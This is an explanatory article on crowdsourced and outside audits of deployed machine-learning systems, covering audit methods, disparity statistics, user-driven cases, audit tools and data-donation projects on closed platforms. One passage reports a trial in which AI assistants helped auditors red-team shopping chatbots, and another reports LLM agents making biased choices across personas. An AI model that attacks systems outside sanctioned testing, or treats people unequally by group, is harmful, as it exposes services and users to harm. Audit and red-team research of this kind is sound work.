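# Crowdsourced audits and public pressure on deployed machine-learning systems

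## Background: outside audits and why companies respond to them

A crowdsourced audit is a test of a machine-learning system by people outside the organisation that runs it, such as users, people affected by the system's decisions, researchers, journalists or campaigners. They have no authority to order a repair, but they can collect evidence of a fault, publish it and press the company to act. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits outside auditors with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and the recall or redesign of deployed systems. However, *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) surveyed audits by academics, journalists, law firms and others, and found that only some led to any such consequence.

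### Faults that appear only in use

A machine-learning system is software that takes its behaviour from patterns in a large set of examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Deploying a system means making it available for real use, by the public or by a company's own staff. Deployed systems include chatbots and programs that rank search results or score job applicants.

Machine-learning systems learn their rules from data, so a developer can't find mistakes by reading through rules that someone wrote. The developer has to test the system on examples, which can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Someone also has to decide what to look for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. As Raji and colleagues recount, it therefore missed that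 the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

The people harmed by a fault are often not the people who bought the product. A vendor of policing software listens to police officers, but residents of the streets they patrol may want something quite different from it. After release, developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for it, so a sound test result can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), which proposed the term in its title for tests that users start and carry out themselves, argues that formal audits can also have major blind spots and that some critical faults surface only once people use the system in daily life.

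### Who carries out an audit

An audit is a systematic test of a system's behaviour that yields evidence others can check. For example, an auditor might put the same question to a chatbot 500 times in fixed wording, save every reply and count the offensive ones against a stated definition. A single screenshot of an offensive reply is only a complaint, though it may be a useful lead. The method is older than machine learning. According to *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024), government economists developed the first audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits of public algorithms and found that 21 dealt mainly with discrimination and 29 with distortion, such as a search engine that favours certain news outlets.

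A company's own staff carry out internal audits. They can see the code and training data and catch faults before release, but they work for the company they are auditing. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that the public does not regard internal audits as independent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of leading AI developers and found internal audit almost entirely absent from them. Microsoft got the highest mark for internal audit, 50%, for a sentence placing its policy under the company's general internal audit.

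A company can instead hire a firm to do the audit. The firm brings an outside view, but the client pays it and usually sets the terms. Birhane and colleagues even class hired auditors as internal, because a contract ties them to the company they examine. Their example is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, defined its scope, and then drew criticism for misrepresenting the analysis. HireVue stopped using facial analysis only after a campaign group filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

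Outside auditors have no contract with the company they audit, so they choose what to examine, what to ask and when to publish. Hacohen (2025), in *User-based algorithmic auditing*, argues that audits by a platform's users are useful partly as a check on what the platform reports about itself. But outside auditors can see little of the system, companies can easily ignore them, and some companies retaliate.

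### Closed-box and open-box access

Closed-box access means testing through the public product only: the auditor supplies inputs and records outputs. The Markup, an American news outlet, investigated Amazon's product ranking from the outside in this manner. It collected data on where products appeared and trained a model of its own to predict their positions from various factors. Open-box access means testing with the code, the model or internal documents. Researchers who studied the algorithm of AMS, Austria's public employment service, worked from documentation that they had permission to read, which is a modest form of it. Fuller forms include the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model does. (Much of the literature says "black-box" and "white-box" for the two.)

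*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats closed-box access as the minimum any auditor needs, and notes that it lets an auditor query an AI system repeatedly and observe its actual behaviour. According to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, an auditor who can only query a system cannot separate the model from the filters around it or trace a fault to the training data, and will probably overlook rare failures that no ordinary input triggers. The two positions are compatible. Outputs are enough to prove that a system treats two groups differently, but an auditor needs access to the system's internals to establish why or to rule out a hidden fault. Brundage and colleagues add that developers may keep some systems for internal use or for selected customers, so the public cannot query them at all.

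### Disparity, and how much of it is chance

A disparity is a difference between groups of people in a system's error rate or in the outcomes it gives them. Outsiders usually have to infer it from a sample, which can be misleading if it is small.

Suppose someone suspects that a photo tool favors the faces of one group. She runs the tool on 100 pairs of photographs, each with one person from group A and one from group B, and it picks A 60 times and B 40 times. Twitter users ran informal tests of this sort on the site's automatic image cropping.

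A tool with no preference would behave like a fair coin, and 100 tosses seldom give exactly 50 heads. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far such counts stray, is the square root of 100 × ½ × ½, which is 5, so a count of 60 is two standard deviations from an even split. By exact calculation, a tool with no preference would produce a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 5.7% of the time. The result is only suggestive, and it narrowly misses the 5% threshold that researchers conventionally use. The tool's long-run rate of choosing A could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to about 70%.

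If she runs 1,000 pairs and gets the same proportion, 600 to 400, the standard deviation grows only to about 16. The distance from an even split grows to 100, which is more than six standard deviations. A fair tool would produce such a result less than once in a billion tests. The plausible range for the long-run rate shrinks to between 57% and 63%.

Crowds make the small-sample problem worse. If 20 users each put 100 pairs through a fair tool, there is a 69% chance that at least one of them gets a split of 60 to 40 or worse, and that user is the most likely to post the result.

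A larger sample does not correct a flaw in the test's design. If the photographs of group A happen to be brighter, a clear preference across 1,000 pairs may be a preference for brightness rather than for the group. A gap can also be statistically clear without being important. With 100,000 pairs, even a split of 50.5 to 49.5 would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Deciding whether a gap is too large requires choosing a standard. Birhane and colleagues mention the four-fifths rule from American hiring, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign. With a 60 to 40 split, group B's rate is two-thirds of group A's, well below that threshold.

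### Why a company that owes outsiders nothing may give way

Good evidence obliges nobody to act on it. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, set out a formal model of what happens next. An activist makes a demand, offers a reward for meeting it (public praise, say, or an end to the campaign) and threatens harm for refusing. The company concedes only if

π(new) + r ≥ π(old) − h

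where π(old) is its profit if it carries on as before, π(new) its profit if it meets the demand, r the value of the reward and h the harm. Put differently, changing must cost no more than the harm avoided plus the reward gained. Some targets in the model refuse on principle whatever the sums come to. The activist, for its part, must be believable both in threatening harm and in promising to stop. A crowd of angry users is badly placed to make the promise, since nobody can call the crowd off.

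In practice the harm is uncertain, so the company has to multiply each possible loss by its probability. The invented figures below describe a vendor before and after a newspaper reports a disparity in its product. The vendor could remove the disparity by retraining the model, which would cost $3 million.

| Possible loss | Size | Expected cost before the report | Expected cost after the report |
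|---|---|---|---|
| A large customer leaves | $15m | 10% chance: $1.5m | 30% chance: $4.5m |
| A lawsuit succeeds | $20m | 5% chance: $1.0m | 5% chance: $1.0m |
| Key staff resign | $1m | 30% chance: $0.3m | 50% chance: $0.5m |
| Total | | $2.8m | $6.0m |

Before the report, the vendor saves money by doing nothing. Afterwards, retraining costs less than doing nothing, provided it removes the whole risk. But an apology may cost even less. If a $100,000 apology would calm customers enough to cut the $6 million risk to $2 million, the total would be $2.1 million, less than retraining, and the fault would remain. Whether the vendor fixes the fault therefore depends largely on whether outsiders can keep an apology from satisfying customers.

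Embarrassment often hurts a company more than losing users, the loss that boycotters tend to have in mind. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research quotes the management scholar Brayden King as saying that a typical boycott barely affects sales. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) describes King's study of 133 boycotts between 1990 and 2005, in which the target's share price fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national press coverage and about a quarter of the boycotts won a concession. King counted only boycotts that national newspapers had noticed, so the rate for all boycotts is probably lower. In a separate study of protests, reported by BYU News, King and Sarah Soule found that the damage depended on how much space the media gave the story. They had expected bigger crowds to do more damage but found no such effect.

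Losing contracts can make a company change even if the public has never heard of it. Baron and Diermeier describe how the Rainforest Action Network tried to stop a timber company from logging old forests by pressuring the shops that bought its wood. The company gave in after the shops did. Companies also need to recruit and keep staff, and campaigners can discourage students from applying for jobs, while employees pay attention to what their employer stands for. Lawsuits and regulation are slower, but they can force a company to act. After audits by journalists, a settlement with the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its audience-selection tools for housing advertisements.

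Companies seem to have less incentive to fix the AI faults that outsiders most often study. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, measured how share prices moved after 120 AI failures at listed companies. Firm value fell overall. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of cases where a system malfunctioned or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases of harm to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Their explanation is that such harm falls on everyone, so no single victim can hold the company to account. In the table's terms, the probability of loss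 is close to zero until someone outside the company increases it.

### Five steps from fault to repair

A case that ends in a repaired system passes through finding, evidence, publicity, response and re-testing.

Noticing that something is wrong falls largely to outsiders, since companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues examined. The next step is to gather evidence by turning the suspicion into a count that another person can repeat, with the precautions about chance and matching described above. Birhane and colleagues found that academic auditors put most of their effort into this step and comparatively little into discovering harms or communicating results. Publicity then gives the company more to lose by doing nothing, and it works better when the auditor names a particular company and asks for a particular change.

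An organisation may respond to an audit with silence, a denial, a statement or the removal of the individual outputs that drew criticism. It may also make a design change, altering the model, its data, its safeguards or the product around it, or it may stop building or using the system because of its harms. Outsiders may at first be unable to tell a design change from a patch that fixes only the reported outputs. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

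Outsiders can check a company's fix by repeating the original measurement on the new version of the system. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) did this with the companies named in Gender Shades, an audit of commercial face-analysis software. Reusing the original test cases makes the two results comparable, and adding new ones that the developer could not prepare for guards against a fix that works only on the original cases.

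## How ordinary users find and test faults

Ordinary users catch faults that professional testers miss, partly because they have experienced prejudice that the testers have not. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, asked 23 people to look for harmful behavior, first in Google's image search and then, for 14 days, in whatever systems they happened to use. Over the two weeks, participants submitted 160 reports with evidence, on subjects including race, gender, religion, disability and body type. The researchers paid $5 a report for up to six reports per person, so at least 22 reports were unpaid. Where people looked, and what struck them as wrong, depended heavily on the biases they had experienced or seen, so what a crowd finds is limited by who takes part. In this study, nobody who called themselves very conservative volunteered, and about twice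 as many women as men took part.

### From suspicion to demand: Yelp's review filter

No researcher sets the task in an everyday audit, so users have to find one another and devise a test. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* collects 15 cases and describes four stages: users notice a problem, tell others, form and test explanations, and seek a remedy. Some audits skip a stage or return to an earlier one. The long dispute over Yelp's review filter went through all four.

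Yelp publishes customers' reviews of local businesses, and its software decides which reviews to recommend and which to filter out. From about 2011, small-business owners noticed that after they turned down a call from Yelp's advertising sales team, good reviews vanished from their pages and bad ones moved to the recommended page. Many owners in different places noticed this at around the same time, just by using the site. They raised it on Yelp's discussion forum, where reviewers joined in.

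The owners suspected that Yelp hid good reviews to push businesses into buying advertising. They tested this by watching what happened to their reviews after each sales call. Some reviewers visited businesses and posted reviews to see whether the reviews would appear. Others on the forum thought the filter was rejecting reviewers who looked fake because they had no profile picture, few friends, or only a handful of very short or extreme reviews. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* reports that owners filed almost 700 lawsuits over the years, none of them successful, and attributes the failures to a lack of scientific evidence.

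The forum's tests could hardly have produced such evidence. Owners who refused a sales call and kept their reviews had no reason to post about it, so most of the cases on the forum fitted the theory. A sound test would have compared businesses that refused advertising with similar businesses that bought it.

Guests at hotels listed on Booking.com could test for a fault much more easily than the Yelp owners, who had publicity but no proof. Some guests gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category and expected a total of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site calculated 2.5. Anyone could repeat this and get the same answer. The site had no forum, so guests warned each other in their hotel reviews, and the press took little notice. Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* describes these changes as likely indirect results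 of the complaints.

How much evidence an audit needs depends on the kind of fault. When Google Photos labeled a picture of Black people "gorillas", one example was enough, because users felt that the software should never do this. But when the researcher Latanya Sweeney found that a search for her own name brought up advertisements for arrest records, she had to search many names to show that such advertisements appeared more often for names common among Black Americans. Everyday audits work well for faults that a single example can show, but statistical faults are harder because most users know little about sampling or comparison groups.

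Users sometimes try to correct a fault themselves. People who believed that TikTok was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ creators and people of color deliberately watched and commented on those videos to raise their ranking. Users may also find that a problem persists after a company says it has fixed it. Google announced in 2020 that it had dealt with gender stereotypes in its translation tool, but in 2021 users found the same problem in other languages.

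### Who does which work

In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) analyzed 17,984 Twitter posts from four cases. The cases were Twitter's image cropping; ImageNet Roulette, an art project that showed the often offensive labels an image classifier gave to people's photographs; Portrait AI, an app that redrew users as old European paintings and often turned people of color white; and Apple Card, a credit card that appeared to give husbands far higher limits than their wives. The researchers sorted 1,800 posts by hand into five kinds of auditing work and trained a classifier, which was 88% accurate, to sort the rest.

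| Work done by the post | Image cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing an explanation or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Supplying evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Passing on news and findings | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Adding social or technical context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacting emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

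Very few people do the analytical work. Depending on the case, 86% to 94% of participants posted only once. The most frequent posters seldom got the most attention. In every case except the cropping one, only one account was among both the ten most frequent posters and the ten with the most likes and reposts.

Evidence did not guarantee a remedy. The Portrait AI case had the highest share of posts with evidence but attracted few news articles, and many of the people who posted their portraits weren't trying to audit anything. The developer added an apology to the app's description and promised a fix, which had not arrived by the time of the study. In the cropping case, most posts expressed anger or amusement, and Twitter apologized within days. Complaints about Apple Card, some of them from celebrities, led New York's financial regulator to open an investigation just as quickly, but about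 a year and a half later it reported no unlawful discrimination. Li and colleagues conclude that short emotional posts help an audit succeed by attracting journalists and officials, but four cases chosen for their prominence can't establish that. The Apple Card case does show that a crowd can prompt an investigation before anyone has shown that the fault exists.

The discussions were also fragmented. The 2,408 Apple Card posts were spread across 2,071 separate conversations, so most people were adding accounts to a collection that nobody had organized.

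### Tools that organize the work

Researchers have built tools to turn such scattered impressions into usable evidence. IndieLabel, which Michelle Lam and colleagues presented in 2022, lets people without technical training audit a toxicity classifier, software that scores online comments for abusiveness. A proper check requires judging thousands of comments, far more than a volunteer will read, so the user labels only a few. IndieLabel estimates her opinion of the rest by collaborative filtering, as Park, Barreto and colleagues describe in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026). Film services use the same technique to recommend films. It finds people whose past ratings resemble the user's and assumes that she would agree with them about the rest. She can then go straight to the comments where her estimated opinion and the classifier's score differ widely.

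Lam and colleagues had 17 non-technical participants audit a comment classifier with a tool that predicts a user's opinions and shows where the classifier seems to disagree. The participants rediscovered problems that expert audits had reported and found some that experts had largely overlooked, such as veiled hate that the classifier let through and reclaimed slurs that it wrongly flagged. Users still have to read the comments before reporting them, because an apparent disagreement may only mean that the tool predicted their opinion wrongly.

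WeAudit is for auditing image generators, which produce pictures from written prompts. Users can compare two prompts side by side, review earlier results, browse worked examples from expert audits, and see which topics other users have covered. In the report form, they describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a repaired output would look like. Other people can then discuss the report and check whether it makes sense.

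In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 university students tested the image generator Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes and could then use the discussion forum for three weeks. They filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until seeing them beside the pictures for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. On average, students tried about five sets of prompts for each report.

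Students who viewed more of the worked examples filed more reports per prompt, with a correlation of 0.77, but many of their reports were close variations on the examples. The display of neglected topics did not spread the effort very far, since race and gender together made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. In the forum, 17 students left 62 comments. Some of the most active commenters had filed only one or two reports, and one reported enjoying the discussion more than the auditing.

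WeAudit doesn't solve the problem of small samples. One commenter described a batch of six pictures, but a generator that drew men and women equally often would produce all men in about one of every 64 batches that size.

The researchers also paid 84 crowd workers to check the reports. On average, 80% of the checkers said they could see why the reporter found the output harmful. In a few cases, the whole research team understood the complaint but most of the checkers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reporters belonged to minorities with few members among the checkers. If so, a majority vote would throw out the reports that a company's own staff are least likely to write.

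### Letting a crowd decide what matters

A crowd can also rank faults that someone else has found. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, tried this on AI agents, which are language models that make decisions and carry out tasks for a user. They created 20 invented personas for each of several races, gender identities and political leanings, and had GPT-5.4 play each one. All the personas faced the same everyday choice between two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The researchers measured each disparity as the share of personas choosing an action in the group that chose it most, minus the share in the group that chose it least. In one case, 25% of the "very conservative" personas filled in the census online, compared with all of those in the other political groups, a disparity of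 75 percentage points.

The researchers took their situations from a US government survey of how Americans spend their time, and found 506 cases of statistically significant disparity. They searched for these cases deliberately. If a combination of activity and type of group produced no significant disparity, the software could try up to three new scenarios. With a 5% threshold and four attempts, an unbiased agent would have up to a 19% chance of producing a "case", so the 506 cases can't be used to estimate how common such bias is. Most are probably not flukes, though. When the researchers reran 306 of them on models from Google and Alibaba, the groups' choices fell in broadly the same order in more than nine cases out of ten.

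Those 306 cases went to 500 American adults, who saw two at a time and chose the one that more urgently needed a review for bias. From their 8,010 choices the researchers calculated a priority score for every case with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that if two cases have scores a and b, people prefer the first with probability

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

so equal scores mean an even split, and a case that keeps winning against strong rivals ends up near the top.

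Individuals barely agreed with one another, making the same choice on repeated pairs only 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The pooled choices still showed a pattern, with 70 cases clearly above or below the average, compared with 17 when the choices were randomly shuffled. People prioritized decisions with serious consequences and cases in which every persona in a group had chosen the same way. In written explanations, some also favored situations that affect nearly everyone, such as meals. The size of the disparity mattered only for political groups, and the area of life explained 6.4% of the variation in scores.

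The explanations, from 88 participants, also show a weakness of crowd judgment. Participants often considered whether a disparity seemed true to life, and some did not object if it did. In one case, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, while another thought that it "definitely fits". Eight participants defended disparities with stereotypes of their own, and seven rejected disparities because they contradicted a stereotype. One of the seven said the numbers must be wrong because women pay more attention to children. In another case, every non-binary persona insisted on making its own name tag. That case ranked 276th out of 306, and one participant called it believable.

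A crowd ranking is a poor test of whether a disparity is harmful, especially for small groups with few members among the judges. It is more useful for deciding what to examine next, provided that someone also reads the explanations from judges who disagreed.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

AI assistants can do some of the work of an audit. Park and colleagues built a system with four assistants for testing shopping chatbots. One suggests things to try on the chatbot, another flags possible failures in its replies, a third drafts the report, and the fourth combines the finished reports for the company's staff. The human auditor decides what to try, what counts as a failure and what to submit.

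In a trial, 71 auditors worked both with and without the assistants. Their average attack success rate was 14.2% with the assistants and 4.0% without them, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks with assistance. However, the suggestions influenced what people tried next and sometimes narrowed it. Auditors frequently accepted the flagged failures and drafted reports with little change. This is worrying because people were involved for their judgment. If they mostly approve what the software proposes, a company gets more reports but fewer independent opinions.

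Four practitioners who evaluate AI systems then reviewed the results. They wanted to know which areas the audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a repair. They also wanted evidence that the AI assistants were reliable, since the assistants would themselves need testing and maintenance.

### What stops practitioners from acting on reports

A company may not act on even a well-made report. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had tried involving users in testing. The practitioners valued the results, and five had used direct quotations from users to persuade colleagues that a problem deserved attention. One said that users' bad experiences moved business managers far more than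 graphs did.

Quotations may get people to listen, but all 12 practitioners interviewed said they also needed clear numbers for managers and colleagues. When one answered a request for a percentage with a more complicated account, a product manager called it "distracting and counterproductive". User reports don't convert easily into percentages, because the one person out of 40 who objects may be the only one who recognizes the insult. In ordinary data labeling, a company would discard the worker who disagreed with everyone else. Someone has to read the explanations in an audit, and one interviewee did not know how to pick out the valuable ones from thousands of reports.

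Companies also struggle to reach the right people. Six of the 12 practitioners recruited testers mainly through personal contacts or existing customers, which left out communities where they had neither. All 12 faced privacy or legal limits on asking testers about their background, so they often couldn't tell whose experience a report represented. One said that data scientists wouldn't approve research with a neglected group without large-scale evidence, which didn't exist because the company had never counted the group among its users.

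Eight of the 12 interviewees said companies listen to some users more than others. One expected the business team to prioritize a complaint from a large group of researchers at a major institute over the same complaint from a single user at a community college, and called this "yelling power". Another said business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside the product's target audience. The interviewees cared about fairness and most worked at large American companies, so conditions elsewhere may well be worse.

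Six practitioners said that fear of bad publicity is one reason companies hesitate to invite users to look for faults, and one recalled testers who posted the worst outputs on social media instead of reporting them. But the same fear also gets faults repaired. In the interviews about WeAudit, Deng and colleagues found that practitioners liked seeing users express surprise at a report, because it helped them tell which faults would cause trouble if somebody posted them on Twitter. A user who reports privately gives up the threat of publicity and lets the company alone decide whether to repair the fault. Deng and colleagues suggest a compromise from computer security, in which the user keeps quiet for a fixed period and is free to publish if the company has not repaired the fault by then.

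## Pooling volunteers' data from closed platforms

Personalized feeds are much harder to check than Booking.com's review scores, which anyone could verify because the site treated every review alike. YouTube, TikTok and Instagram choose what to show each person largely based on what that person has watched, liked and skipped, so an auditor who opens one account learns only about that account. A friend's feed might look different because of the friend's age or politics, or because the friend watched a fishing video last week.

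Auditors can study a closed platform with sockpuppets, which are fake accounts that follow a script. To isolate a cause, an auditor can give two of them the same history except for one detail and compare the results. But a scripted account has no friends or years of viewing history, so its feed may look little like a real person's. To learn what real people see, auditors can ask for data donations, in which volunteers hand over records of what a system showed them or decided about them.

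### How data donation works

Many projects use a browser extension, a small program that volunteers add to their web browser. It reads each page as the volunteer sees it and sends the auditors the relevant parts, including recommendations the volunteer ignored. Most extensions work only on computers, so they miss whatever people watch in phone apps.

Other projects ask volunteers to download their own data from the platform, which European data-protection law entitles them to do. These files cover phone use and may go back years. But the company decides what goes into them, and a viewing history typically lists the videos a person played and omits those they scrolled past.

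The data volunteers share can reveal their health, sexuality or friends. The safest projects remove personal details on the volunteer's own device. Port, an open-source tool from Dutch researchers, extracts only the fields a study needs from the file a volunteer has downloaded from the platform, shows them to the volunteer, and sends them only if the volunteer agrees.

Auditors can then compare groups, for instance by asking volunteers how they voted and checking whether the two sides receive different news. The number of posts collected is a poor guide to how much such a comparison can show, because posts from one person's feed resemble each other. If N posts come from volunteers who supply m posts each, they carry about as much information as

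N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent posts, where ρ is the correlation between two posts from the same feed. With 1,000 volunteers, 1,000 posts each and a correlation of only 0.05, a million posts are worth about 20,000.

Recruiting more volunteers won't help if they aren't representative of the platform's users. Suppose 20% of users are annoyed with the platform, and 6% of the recommendations they get are unwanted, compared with 2% for everyone else. The average across all users is 2.8%. If annoyed users make up 60% of the volunteers, the audit will find 4.4%, however many people join. Auditors can correct for this by giving each annoyed volunteer less weight, but only if they know which volunteers are annoyed and what share of all users are. Correcting for age or sex is easier because official statistics cover both.

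An experiment is less vulnerable to bias from who volunteers. If the auditors assign volunteers to groups at random, each group should contain about the same share of annoyed people, and a difference between the groups is probably real. The difference may still be larger or smaller among people who would never volunteer.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube's controls

Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, has run both kinds of study. It launched an extension called RegretsReporter in September 2020 and had its first findings, from 37,380 users, by July 2021. In that version, volunteers reported YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended 71% of them, and volunteers reported recommended videos 40% more often than videos they had searched for. However, someone who installs RegretsReporter probably distrusts recommendations already, and may be quicker to report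 a bad one than a bad search result.

The second study, Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, was an experiment testing whether YouTube's feedback tools let users manage their recommendations, as YouTube says they do. It drew on data from 22,722 volunteers and a survey of 2,757 participants. The volunteers were adults who agreed to donate their data when they installed Mozilla's extension. The extension recorded what they watched and which feedback buttons they clicked, and Mozilla deleted their IP addresses, which can reveal a rough location, within 90 days. Collection ran from December 2021 to June 2022, according to Price (2022) in *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think*. The Deccan Herald put the number of recommendations covered at more than 567 million.

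Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes an extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to six groups. In four of them, clicking the button sent YouTube a different type of feedback: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the fifth group, the button did nothing. The sixth group saw no button, so that Mozilla could test whether an easier control made people give more feedback.

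The researchers paired each video a volunteer rejected with every video that YouTube later recommended to that person. A pair counted as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar under Mozilla's written policy. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and Mozilla trained a model on their judgments to estimate similarity in the rest.

The table combines the bad-recommendation rates that Tubefilter reported with the reductions that Engadget reported. The rates apply to the pairs that the assistants checked.

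| What the button told YouTube | Bad recommendations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The 39% overstates the share of unwanted videos in an ordinary feed, because Mozilla had used an early version of its model to pick out pairs for the assistants. Mozilla itself warns that the absolute rates are unrepresentative. Over all pairs, the rate in the group with the dummy button was about 2.3%. At that rate, someone who rejected a video would find two or three like it in 100 later recommendations. If the best control also cut this rate by 43%, the number would fall to between one and two.

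The dummy button was important because bad recommendations became rarer over the weeks, while the effect of the controls did not change significantly. A simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed this decline to the controls. Volunteers may have made the same mistake. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports that 27.6% of those surveyed said the unwanted videos had stopped after they used the controls. According to DataEthics, 39.3% felt that the controls had done nothing. People in the dummy group could presumably still use YouTube's own buttons, so the true effects may be slightly larger than measured.

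"Don't recommend channel" is the control with the clearest stated effect, and it mostly worked. Videos from a rejected channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the dummy group and about 0.1% in the group that used this control. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel themselves, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every such recommendation. Volunteers with the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 for those without it. Because a few people clicked very often, that difference was statistically significant only after Mozilla excluded everyone with more than 50 submissions.

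*The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little* reports that YouTube rejected the study, saying its method ignored how the controls actually work. A spokesperson told The Verge that the controls deliberately do not block whole topics or viewpoints, since this could create echo chambers. This is a fair objection to treating every similar video as a failure, because a person who dislikes one horror film may want to see others. But it also supports one of Mozilla's main requests, which was that YouTube label each control with what it would do, such as blocking future recommendations on a topic. Few users could guess from the word "dislike" that it would remove only about one in eight similar videos. YouTube did not announce a change to the controls in response.

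### Comparing what political groups see

The Markup, the news outlet that had studied Amazon's rankings, tried to reduce self-selection by using a paid panel. Its Citizen Browser project, announced in 2020, set out to recruit about 1,200 people across the United States through a survey company. Participants installed a special browser and used it to log in to Facebook. The software regularly captured their feeds and removed personal details before the journalists saw the data. Payment attracts people who don't care about algorithms, but people willing to install monitoring software are still somewhat unusual.

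The Markup used the panel to check Mark Zuckerberg's statement to the US Senate in October 2020 that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups to its users. In January 2021, The Markup reported that such groups were still among those Facebook recommended most to the panel, especially to panelists who had voted for Donald Trump. Senator Edward Markey demanded an explanation, and Facebook blamed technical problems. When The Markup looked again in June, it still found political groups among the recommendations. One user's data could not have shown this pattern, since a single recommendation might be a glitch.

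A newer audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025), compared two Twitter timelines for each of 806 volunteers recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the posts that the ranking algorithm had chosen for each person and those the same person would have seen at that moment in chronological order. Among political posts, anger appeared in 62% of the algorithm's selections and 52% of the chronological ones, and hostility towards the other political side in 46% and 38%. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selections overall, but did not prefer its political ones.

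Because each volunteer supplied both sets of posts, the gap can't be due to angry people following angry accounts. The figures are from early 2023, though, and Twitter, now called X, has since changed its ranking system. Without a standing panel, researchers would have to recruit volunteers again to learn whether the gap remains.

### Facebook's privacy argument

Facebook closed down two data-donation projects in the summer of 2021. The first was the Ad Observatory at New York University, where Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues studied political advertising. Thousands of volunteers had installed its browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were targeted. Facebook already published an archive of political advertisements, but researchers can't tell from a company's archive alone what it leaves out.

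Facebook ordered the team to stop in October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, and disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. The company argued that the extension scraped its site (copied data automatically) and collected information about people who had never agreed to take part. It also cited the privacy program that a Federal Trade Commission order required it to run. That order followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's quiz app had gathered data on its users' friends.

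The researchers answered that the people who hadn't agreed were advertisers, whose names and messages were public anyway. Mozilla reviewed the extension's code and also concluded that it did not collect data about the volunteers' friends. The Federal Trade Commission's acting head of consumer protection then wrote to Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook's precedent was serious, but its argument did not apply well to this extension.

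About 1,500 volunteers installed an extension from AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, that recorded which posts Instagram placed in their feeds. The group concluded from this data that Instagram favored pictures showing bare skin, which Facebook disputed. The project was harder to defend because an Instagram feed consists mostly of posts by other people, who had not volunteered. In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms of service and possibly European data-protection law, and that it would move to "more formal engagement" if they did not resolve the matter.

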